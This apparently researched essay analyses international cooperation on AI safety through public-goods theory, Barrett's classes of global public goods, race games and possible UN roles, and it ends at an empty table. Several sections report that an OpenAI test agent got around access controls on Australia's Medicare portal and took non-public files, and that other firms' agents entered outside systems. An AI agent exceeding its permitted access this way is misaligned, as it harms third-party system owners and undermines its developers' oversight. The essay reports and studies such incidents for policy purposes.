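# International cooperation on AI safety: the collective action problem and the possible roles of the United Nations

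## What makes AI safety an international problem?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or behaviour their developers did not intend. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, and companies from those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. People in other countries use these models or are at least connected to the same internet.

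Every country would gain from safe frontier AI, but the burden of making it safe falls on whoever does the research, publishes the findings or holds back a product. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of mismatch for decades in fisheries, air pollution and arms control, and their terms are now also used to discuss AI.

### The basic terms

In a collective action problem, each party acts in its own interest and the whole group ends up worse off than it could be. Suppose ten households share an unlit lane. A lamp costs $60 and is worth $10 to each household, or $100 to all ten. If every household buys one, each gets $100 worth of light for $60 and comes out $40 ahead. But a household deciding alone would spend $60 for only $10 of benefit to itself, so it doesn't buy a lamp. All ten make the same choice, and the lane stays dark. This happens even though nobody is malicious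 or confused, and more information about lamps would not help.

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which the provider cannot practicably exclude anyone. The light is a public good because it does not dim when a neighbour walks home by it, and the household that bought the lamp cannot stop strangers from seeing by it. A half-empty cinema meets only the first condition. It can seat one more person at no loss to the rest of the audience, but cinemas get built because they can turn away people without tickets and therefore charge for entry.

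Free riding means enjoying a public good while others pay for it. If nine households on the lane buy lamps, the tenth gets $90 worth of light for free, which is more than the $40 it would have gained after paying for a lamp of its own. The nine who paid now gain only $30 each, and may start to doubt that contributing is worthwhile.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others, though only costs matter here. A man who burns his garden waste saves himself a drive to the tip, but the smoke forces his neighbours to take in their washing. He will probably burn more than he would if the washing were his. Fines, taxes and liability law are meant to make the person who causes such a cost bear it.

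How well the public-good framework fits AI is an open question. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the framework helps with advanced AI, and looks for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

Arguments about treaties often rely on a distinction between cooperation problems and coordination problems. In a cooperation problem, the parties are tempted to break an agreement even after they have made it. If two rival shops agree to close on Sundays, for example, each can gain by opening while the other is shut. In a coordination problem, the parties only need to settle on the same choice, such as which side of the road to drive on. They may disagree about which option to choose, but once they have settled on one, they have little reason to depart from it. An agreement that addresses a cooperation problem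 has to give the parties a reason to keep their promises. It usually also needs verification, which means checking by inspection, monitoring or technical means that a party does what it promised.

The same activity can involve both a coordination problem and a cooperation problem. If AI developers want a common form for reporting accidents, agreeing on one is a coordination problem. Getting them to fill it in when an accident is embarrassing is a cooperation problem, which a better form will not solve.

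### What safety efforts include

"Safety efforts" is a loose phrase. It covers at least six activities, with different costs:

- Research into how AI models work, why they misbehave and how people can keep control of them.
- Testing of models, before and after release, by the developer, by outside evaluators or by a safety institute, which is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks.
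- Incident reporting: telling the people affected, governments and other developers when a system has done something harmful or unintended.
- Standards, such as agreed methods for running a test or agreed contents for an incident report.
- Security against theft, because someone who copies a trained model gets its abilities and may be able to strip out its safeguards.
- Restraint in development, which means delaying or giving up the training or release of a system that its makers cannot yet control.

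Some safety measures on the list serve a company's own interests more than others. For example, a company has much stronger commercial reasons to protect a model from theft than to delay a product while a rival releases its own.

Even incident reporting, which looks as if it should be among the easiest measures, is difficult. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, acknowledged a separate incident in Germany in 2026, weeks after learning of it. OpenAI said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by AI. The missing standard is a coordination problem. There is also a cooperation problem, because a company that reports a failure takes the bad press alone, while its competitors benefit from the lesson.

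### A breach in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased AI agent, a program built around an AI model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had given the agent internet access and told it to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got around the access controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from papers tabled in the Australian parliament, places this between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Other accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

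The direct damage was small. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. The company had found it during a review of past agent activity, which began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform, in July. Its security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI notified Australia by emailing an address where members of the public can send cybersecurity tips. According to Information Age, staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the message the following afternoon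 in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in New York on 23 September.

Australia then had to clean up after an experiment in which it had no part. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the government set up a taskforce and opened a forensic investigation with help from its cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, and that the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. These burdens were externalities because OpenAI did not have to consider them when it decided how tightly to confine the agent. Some of the effort, though, went into weaknesses that Australia already had, since the portal was ageing and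 the government's own monitoring had failed to notice the intrusion. OpenAI also had work to do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said that the firm was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

The law would normally make those responsible bear such costs, but it may not be able to here. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), says that an offence such as unauthorised access to restricted data requires intent or knowledge, and that an AI agent can have neither because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to attribute the intent to the company, which he considers very difficult if the agent did something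 that its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Hattie did not say whether anyone had committed an offence.

OpenAI also did not think it was obliged to send the email. It and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The theory of collective action predicts something like this, since a duty that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of disclosing breaches when competitors don't. But a company would be wise to tell an angry parliament the same thing regardless, so the statements are only modest evidence for the theory.

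In response, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November and announced a national regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it quickly of incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also raised the possibility of a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Such rules could discourage companies that want to do business in Australia from concealing incidents, but they are less suited to preventing another breach. The agent involved was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models, so a check on products entering the Australian market would not have covered it. The US government is best placed to inspect OpenAI's test environment,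 but the harm in this case occurred outside the United States.

Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the episode is better evidence of how AI harm can cross borders than of how severe it can get. An evaluation at one company reached a foreign government's files over the ordinary internet, and the government learned of it when the company chose to disclose it. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own agents getting into external systems, so the problem does not seem unique to OpenAI. The people most worried about severity base their argument on where capabilities are heading. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly in 2026. At the launch of the panel's first report, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as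 capabilities grow, UN News reported.

### What the parts of the UN can do in law

On the day Albanese announced the breach, leading AI companies warned the UN Security Council about the risks of their own technology and asked governments to work together. The UN's possible responses depend on its Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded it, which gives its organs very unequal powers.

The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, can discuss nearly any subject and make recommendations. Its resolutions do not bind states, except on some internal UN matters, such as the budget and each member's share of it. The Assembly can also create subsidiary bodies, which is how it set up the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, a periodic meeting of governments and others on AI governance. Because the Assembly has no general power to bind states, it cannot give these bodies that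 power.

The Security Council is the only UN organ with the power to compel states. Members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions, and once it finds a threat to international peace it may impose sanctions or authorise force. In 2004, in resolution 1540, it ordered every state to pass laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is probably the nearest precedent for a Council order about a dangerous technology. But such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading AI models, and each country can veto any Council decision that would compel it to act against its will.

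The Secretariat is the UN's staff, headed by the Secretary-General. It prepares the other organs' meetings, writes reports and carries out the tasks they give it. The Secretary-General may bring a threat to the Security Council's attention and may convene advisers, as António Guterres did with the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Governments are not legally bound to follow the advice of such groups.

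Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization, are separate bodies with their own treaties, members and budgets, and they work with the UN by agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, is not formally a specialised agency, but it also has its own founding treaty, in force since 1957, and reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council. These organisations have only the authority over a state that the state has accepted. An AI agency with inspectors would need the same kind of consent, and a treaty that the United States or China declined to join would leave much of frontier AI development outside it.

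All these bodies deal with governments, and none regulates OpenAI. A UN rule would normally apply to the company only through a state that can enforce it.

### From the calls for an agency to December 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, for the most powerful AI systems, and in June Guterres said he favoured the idea. The Security Council held its first debate on AI that July. On 26 October 2023 Guterres convened the Advisory Body for twelve months, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. It delivered its final report in September 2024, the same month that governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, committing to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly settled the terms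 of both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's members in 2026. The UN Panel published its preliminary report shortly before the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Medicare portal had been breached less than three weeks before the meeting, but the breach had not yet been discovered. The AI companies appealed to the Security Council in September, and Australia's plan for a regulator followed in November. At the start of December that plan was not yet law, and the Australian government intended to bring its AI bill to parliament in 2027.

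## Is AI safety a global public good?

In September 2024 a group of AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". If they are right, companies and governments will tend to spend too little on it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a company bears the whole cost of making its systems safer, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also predicts free riding on safety investment.

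That prediction is based on incentives and applies only to the parts of AI safety that are public goods. Some AI safety activities are much closer to being public goods than others. They also differ in how one party's effort combines with another's, which matters more for deciding what an international institution should do.

### Use and exclusion

A good can pass both, either or neither of the two tests for a public good, and Blomquist and colleagues give international examples of all four combinations. An oil reserve that crosses a border is a private good because its owners can keep others out and each barrel can be used only once. Ocean fish are a common good because it is hard to keep fleets out and one fleet's catch leaves less for the next. A satellite network is a club good because an extra user doesn't reduce the service for others, but the operator can cut off anyone who hasn't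 paid. A stable climate is a public good because it passes both tests.

The outcome of AI safety most easily passes both tests for a public good. If the world avoids an engineered pandemic that an AI system helped to design, Peru's protection does not reduce Brazil's, and nobody could exclude Peru from it. But a lot of what companies call safety is ordinary product quality. A law firm that buys an assistant that doesn't invent court cases gets the benefit itself, and a company that sells unreliable assistants will lose business, so competition can provide much of this kind of safety. The public good is the protection that reaches people who did not buy the product.

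Producing this protection takes both private and public goods. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, research money and skilled staff are rivalrous and excludable. An evaluator who spends March testing one company's model cannot test another's that month. Knowledge, by contrast, is non-rivalrous. In 2022 Anthropic published a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. A French or Chinese developer can use the method without leaving any less of it for Anthropic, and once the paper was out Anthropic had little practical way to stop them. If the company had kept the method secret, it would have been a club good that only Anthropic could use.

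### Barrett's five classes

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods into five classes by how countries' efforts combine to supply them. Grace (2016) reproduced his table and applied it to AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an article for the research group AI Impacts. The shortened version below uses "best-shot" for Barrett's "single best effort" and "summed" for his "aggregate effort". The AI examples in the last column are not Barrett's.

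| Class | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is enforcement hard? | Closest AI safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort (best-shot) | The largest single effort | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally | A published alignment method |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate | Containment, security against theft |
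| Aggregate effort (summed) | The total of all efforts | Climate change mitigation, ozone protection | Yes | Incident reports, testing across many models |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear testing | Yes | A halt to a dangerous line of work |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time and for oil tankers | No, once enough countries take part | A common format for tests or reports |

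The classes overlap. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett treated only best-shot, weakest-link and summed supply as ways of combining efforts. He treated coordination and mutual restraint separately, as situations that give countries different incentives. He discussed protection of the ozone layer under both headings, because emissions add up and because countries gain from mutual restraint. An AI safety effort can likewise belong to two classes.

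### Three states with unequal efforts

Suppose that states A, B and C put 9, 5 and 1 units of effort into some safety measure. If the good is summed, the world gets 15. If it is best-shot, the world gets 9, and B and C might as well not have bothered. If it is weakest-link, the world gets 1, and 12 of the 15 units achieve nothing. Here is the supply after one of the states adds a unit:

| Who adds one unit | Summed (was 15) | Best-shot (was 9) | Weakest-link (was 1) |
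|---|---|---|---|
| A, from 9 to 10 | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| B, from 5 to 6 | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| C, from 1 to 2 | 16 | 9 | 2 |

An institution funding a summed good should spend its money wherever a unit of effort is cheapest. For a best-shot good, it should fund A, because B would need five more units to exceed A's effort and C would need nine. For a weakest-link good, it should fund C first, because four more units of effort there would raise the supply from 1 to 5. After that, B and C would both have to increase their effort, so each further unit of supply would take two units of effort.

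The effect of dividing the work equally depends on the class of public good. If each state contributed 5 units, the summed supply would stay at 15, the weakest-link supply would rise from 1 to 5, and the best-shot supply would fall from 9 to 5. A UN programme that spread a research budget evenly over 193 member states could therefore do worse than one that gave it all to the best laboratory, while a programme to improve security could do better by spreading its budget evenly than by concentrating it.

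Whether to fund C or press it depends on why it contributes so little. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, and the countries that still had the disease mostly lacked money rather than will. According to the figures in Barrett's chapter, those countries paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating smallpox within their borders. Outside assistance totaled about $98 million, and the industrial countries then gained about $350 million a year, mainly because they could stop vaccinating. Even with that return on offer, the voluntary contributions were, in Barrett's word, "miserly".

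A frontier AI company with poor security is a different sort of weak link because it can afford to improve. A grant would mostly save it money, so a legal duty is likely to do more good. The stronger parties also need monitoring, because a player's best reply in a weakest-link game is to match the lowest effort, as *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) sets out. In this case, that would bring A and B down to 1.

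### Research and its adoption

A published alignment method, meaning a technique for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, is close to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a method that works, other laboratories' failures don't reduce its value, and nobody has to discover it again. Barrett's example is the two polio vaccines, which countries all over the world have used. The March of Dimes, a private American charity, paid for the research behind both. Blomquist and colleagues put formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property, in the same class. But much research consists of small findings about particular models, and those are closer to a summed good.

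According to Barrett, someone will probably pay for a good that either exists or doesn't if the country with the most to gain values it at more than it costs. Suppose an alignment method would cost $6 billion to develop. If it is worth $8 billion to the United States, the United States has reason to fund it whatever anyone else does. If it is worth $4 billion to the United States, $3 billion to China and $1 billion to everyone else, the world would still gain $2 billion overall, but no country would pay for it alone.

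Grace was fairly hopeful about the technical side of "friendly AI", by which she meant a superintelligence (a system far beyond human abilities) that is safe and works for the benefit of all humanity. She assumed that governments would lead its development. On that assumption, the problems of controlling such a system and giving it the right values resemble asteroid defence, and she expected at least a serious attempt to solve them if the governments were not racing each other. In 2026, however, companies lead frontier development. A company captures a much smaller share of the global benefit than a large country would, so her argument gives less reason to expect enough research from companies.

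The asteroid comparison is also weak because deflecting an asteroid protects every country. Discovering how to align AI protects a country from other people's systems only if those people use the discovery, which may take them time or money. Finding the method is like developing the polio vaccine, and getting everyone to use it is like eradicating polio, which requires every country to take part. *Best practices already exist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that the bottleneck is a lack of political will, not of good practices. That seems too strong for catastrophic risks if Bengio is right that science cannot yet rule them out, but more plausible for routine measures, such as notifying the victims of a breach.

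### Containment and security

Containment means keeping an AI system inside the environment its developers set for it. It is close to a weakest-link good. The classic illustration, repeated in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, is an island surrounded by dykes, where the sea comes in over the lowest dyke however high the others are. Similarly, one agent at one company was enough to breach Australia's Medicare portal, and careful containment at every other company would not have prevented it. Theft works in much the same way. If several companies hold equally capable models, a thief needs to break into only the least protected company.

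AI security fits the weakest-link model only loosely, because two laboratories with poor security are worse than one, and improving the second-worst still helps. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) discusses such intermediate cases, which it calls weaker-link and better-shot. Its examples include the control of computer viruses, which is fairly similar to the control of AI agents. Poor security also matters less around a mediocre model than around a frontier one, because thieves care which model they steal.

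Most countries, moreover, are not links for this purpose, because a state where nobody trains or stores a dangerous model cannot leak one. Blomquist and colleagues would prioritize basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, which includes far more places than the few that host frontier developers. Such broad coverage makes sense for misuse, since a person can misuse a model from almost anywhere. For containment and theft, help or pressure should go to the frontier developers first.

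In his discussion of bioterrorism, Barrett expects countries that do not coordinate to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Each country gets only a fraction of the world's benefit from its own prevention efforts and cannot rely on the others to make theirs. A government could make the same choice about AI by hardening its own networks without regulating the laboratories in its territory.

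### Reports, tests and standards

Incident reports are closest to a summed good. Each report adds to what developers and governments know, and a missing one doesn't make the rest useless. But some contributions matter far more than others. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much, and a reporting scheme made up of small AI companies would have a similar defect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that shared evaluations, standards and incident reporting depend on covering the developers and activities that create the hazard.

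Testing is harder to classify. Anyone can reuse a good test method, so developing one is a best-shot good. Running it on a hundred models takes staff time for each one, and each test adds to the total coverage. If a single untested model could cause a catastrophe, however, testing the other ninety-nine would do little to prevent it, and coverage would be more like a weakest-link good.

A common format for tests or reports is a coordination good, like the language rules in international aviation, one of Barrett's examples. Blomquist and colleagues instead class the development of safety assessment standards as an aggregate effort, and worry that developers will move to countries with lighter rules. They have a different kind of standard in mind. A company might move abroad to escape a rule that every model must pass an expensive test, but not to escape a file format. Such a rule is meant to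 raise the lowest level of effort, which makes it a weakest-link problem and much harder to enforce.

### Restraint

Halting a dangerous line of work falls into the class of mutual restraint. Blomquist and colleagues do not use this class, which is a significant gap because individual developers have less commercial reason to exercise restraint than to make any other safety effort. Grace put mutual restraint at the centre of her analysis, and wanted it to cover both the race to build superintelligence and the way the winner used it. She feared that a government in control of superintelligence would keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies. Other governments would expect this and see any country close to success as a threat. They would then speed up their own programmes and neglect safety, making humanity more likely to lose control of the technology.

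Grace's model was the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, even when it would have gained a military advantage. She thought that a similar taboo might form around superintelligence, perhaps with the help of a treaty, if all the powers able to build it understood the danger equally well. But a government could hide a training run in a data centre much more easily than a nuclear explosion, so an AI taboo would rely on verification in a way that the nuclear taboo does not.

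If the three-state example called for mutual restraint, an institution could not help by funding a little more effort. If A and B stop and C carries on, the danger remains, so the institution would have to find every party capable of the work and persuade each one to refrain. Barrett's table lists mutual restraint as needing no financing. That may be too optimistic for AI, because a company that shelves a finished model gives up the revenue, and it or its government might want compensation.

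### Private and dual-use work

One objection to calling AI safety a public good is that developers can keep some of it private or sell it. A company can treat a monitoring tool as a trade secret, and an auditor can charge for tests. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his review with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) notes that individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous, since the provider can limit it to people who have paid. So where the objection holds, a market can supply some of the safety work.

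Blomquist and colleagues reply that secrecy about methods tends to be temporary in a field accustomed to open papers and open-source code. They also argue that protection extends beyond whoever paid for it. A secret containment method at OpenAI would have protected Medicare's portal from OpenAI's agents just as well as a published one, but not from other developers' agents. Because copying a method costs very little, the world loses whenever a developer goes without an existing one. A high price is most likely to exclude the developers with the weakest safeguards.

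Exploratory safety research needs a lot of money at the start, and rivals who paid nothing can benefit from the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the market therefore probably undersupplies such research and that public grants remain essential. To supplement grants, it suggests legally requiring AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. This would in effect make the companies share the cost of safety research.

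Other safety work is hard to share because it also makes AI systems more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into commercial products. Blomquist and colleagues call this the safety-capability paradox. They class monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms as separable from capabilities, and alignment research, reliability improvements and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems on tasks they could not easily check themselves) as entangled with them. The distinction is unclear even within their paper, which describes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as entangled at one point and as credibly separable at another.

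A state that fears a rival will be reluctant to publish safety research that also advances AI capabilities, even if it would make everyone much safer. Because the two kinds of research are easily confused, developers can also present ordinary capability research as safety research, a practice known as safety-washing. A public fund for safety research would have to guard against paying for such mislabeled work.

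Entanglement does give companies a reason to pay for some safety work, because reliability research also improves their products. Safety work with no commercial use most needs public money, and it is often the work that a state can share with the least risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, likewise says that certain safety advances offer little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. For more sensitive work, Blomquist and colleagues suggest disclosing only selected details or sharing through trusted intermediaries. That would reduce the security risk but give up some of the openness that made the knowledge a public good.

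### Disagreement about what is safe

The public-good argument assumes that everyone wants the good. Anomaly thinks Barrett forgets this when he extends the idea to human rights and to bans on therapeutic cloning, about which people disagree or have no opinion. He distinguishes outcomes that people collectively desire from outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory, and says the framework is persuasive only for outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial. He also objects to counting human rights as a public good on the ground that violations distress people elsewhere. If the distress were the problem, covering up massacres would be a public good too. A government that took AI safety to mean public confidence in AI would have the same reason to hide incidents.

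Blomquist and colleagues show in an appendix that people who call AI safety a global public good mean different things by it. The scientists in Venice focused on catastrophic risks and technical means of verification. A Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 was about the ability to govern AI, with safety alongside reliability and fairness. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy experts signed that September, applied the idea to scientific understanding of AI. The Advisory Body's report extended it to skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. A government could support any one of these and refuse to pay for the others.

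*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers a "People-Centered and AI for Good" approach as common ground despite such differences. The phrase is too broad to settle much, since two governments could endorse it and still disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss a banned political party.

A better reply is to narrow the claim to preventing particular harms. Kaul notes in *Providing (Contested) Global Public Goods* that views differ on where to focus international health efforts and how to maintain peace. Those disputes are largely about means, and hardly any government wants more disease. Similarly, hardly any government wants an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon, so preventing these harms passes Anomaly's test. Governments can still disagree about how likely the harms are, and one that puts the chance at one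 in a million will not delay its AI industry much to reduce that risk.

Costs also divide governments. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developing countries may see safety requirements as obstacles to growth, just as many of them saw emissions limits. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the same aim but have different obligations. A safety rule that applied only to frontier models would partly follow this principle, because poor countries would bear almost none of the burden.

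### Who is responsible?

Calling AI safety a public good can also understate the leading developers' responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues observe that people often, and reasonably, treat AI safety as the responsibility of advanced AI companies and the leading states. If the whole world must supply safety, that responsibility may be diluted among 193 governments. In the Medicare case, OpenAI and Australia both failed to supply enough security, but OpenAI built the agent and gave it internet access. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that a firm may invest less in safety if it expects to have to give away the advances it paid for.

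However, everyone does not have to pay equally for something that benefits everyone. For containment, the concept of an externality is a better guide to who should pay, and it implies that the developer should. The public-good argument is better suited to research, where a subsidy can reward a company for producing knowledge that its rivals will use. Barrett's classes further narrow the set of relevant parties, because containment and restraint depend only on those able to cause the harm.

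Blomquist and colleagues favour starting with national and regional rules, partly to keep responsibility clear. They cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which led the United States to improve safety at home before it contributed to international standards. They also suggest that powerful states might act as a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for parties with enough at stake to supply a public good regardless of what others do. The United States could enforce safety rules on its own companies for its own reasons, and much of the world would benefit. But if it acted without consulting China, it might worsen an AI race.

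They conclude that the remedy should match the problem, and that an international agreement wastes effort where individual organisations can do the work themselves. OpenAI, for example, can repair its own test environment without a treaty, but halting a dangerous line of research needs the agreement of every developer able to continue it.

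## Are states and companies free riding, racing or waiting for one another?

Whether developers can reach such an agreement depends on what each would do if it expected the others to stop. Some would keep building anyway and need a penalty to make them stop, while others would gladly stop if they were confident that their rivals would too. The two kinds look the same from outside because both are still building. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to distinguish them.

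### One table and three games

Suppose that states A and B can each restrain their frontier AI development or rush it. The numbers show how much each state values the outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by rushing and 4 by restraining. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by restraining. Each therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the example of the unlit lane. The model fits AI if the state that gets ahead wins a lasting military or commercial advantage and can keep its own system under control.

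A penalty can solve a prisoner's dilemma, but promises don't, because each side gains by breaking them. A fine worth more than 1 point makes rushing worse than restraint if the rival is restrained, and a fine worth more than 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half the violations, the fine has to be twice as large.

Repetition can deter a state from rushing, as a fine would. Suppose that the states play many rounds, and that each restrains until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A state that rushes first gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so restraint is the better choice if the chance of a further round is always at least one in three. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, the chance has to be at least 69 per cent. Repetition also fails if one side can win the race outright, because the other then has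 no later round in which to punish it.

If the lone rusher's payoff falls from 5 to 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. The lower payoff reflects a belief that winning alone isn't worth much, perhaps because the winner could not control what it had built or because the loser would soon copy it. Each state now does best to restrain if the other restrains and to rush if the other rushes. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from rushing, so restraint pays when *p* is above 2/3. Two states that would both rather stop will keep racing if each puts the other's chance of stopping at 60 per cent. Verification suits this game because neither side wants to cheat a partner it knows is keeping its word.

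The third game returns the lone rusher's payoff to 5 and sets "both rush" to −1. It is called chicken, after the dare in which two drivers steer straight at each other. Each side now does worse if both race than if it loses the race. That would be true if the danger came mostly from haste, because a state developing AI alone would have time for precautions and two states racing each other would not. Each side wants the other to give way, and restraint is the better choice only if the other side is less than 50 per cent likely to restrain. Convincing A that B is cautious would therefore encourage A to rush. The remedy is an agreement on who yields and what they get in return, such as a share in the winner's project.

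In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) before OpenAI did, and to start assisting it. The promise requires OpenAI to yield, but leaves OpenAI to judge which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are to AGI.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. These matches are a reasonable first guess, but the right game depends on what governments and companies believe about the payoffs, and their beliefs may differ. If A thinks it is in a stag hunt and B thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, verification will stop reassuring A once it shows that B is rushing.

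If both states valued a mutual race at more than 4, say because they expected new medicines and growth and thought the danger small, they would have no collective action problem between them. Both would get what they wanted, and any harm would fall on everyone else. Game theorists call this deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure in its individual rounds, where two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each and two who both develop safely get 1 each. The whole race is a dilemma because risk builds up over the rounds. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each in total, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Mutual safety therefore comes out ahead once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent. A government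 that puts that chance at 5 per cent would prefer a mutual race to mutual safety, and one that puts it at 20 per cent would prefer mutual safety.

### How a race wears down safety

The two-by-two table treats safety as a yes-or-no choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let it vary, which shows how far a race can push it down. Their model works like this:

1. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ.
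2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level. A winner with safety of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

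When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth the safety level times the enmity, because the difference matters only if the system works. But the cut also makes the team's own system more dangerous, which matters to the team only if it wins, and each of *n* equal teams has a one in *n* chance of winning. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss. This happens at a safety level of μ divided by the product of enmity and *n*, or at complete safety if that value is more than 1.

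The number of teams matters because it changes how much each team risks by cutting safety. With two teams, each expects to win half the time, so it has a fairly strong reason to worry about the safety of its own system. With five, each expects to win only one time in five, so it has less to lose from building a risky system, but cutting safety a little still gives it the same advantage.

Working through the formulas with μ set at 2, so that dropping all precautions is worth half the full range of capability, gives these chances of disaster:

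| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
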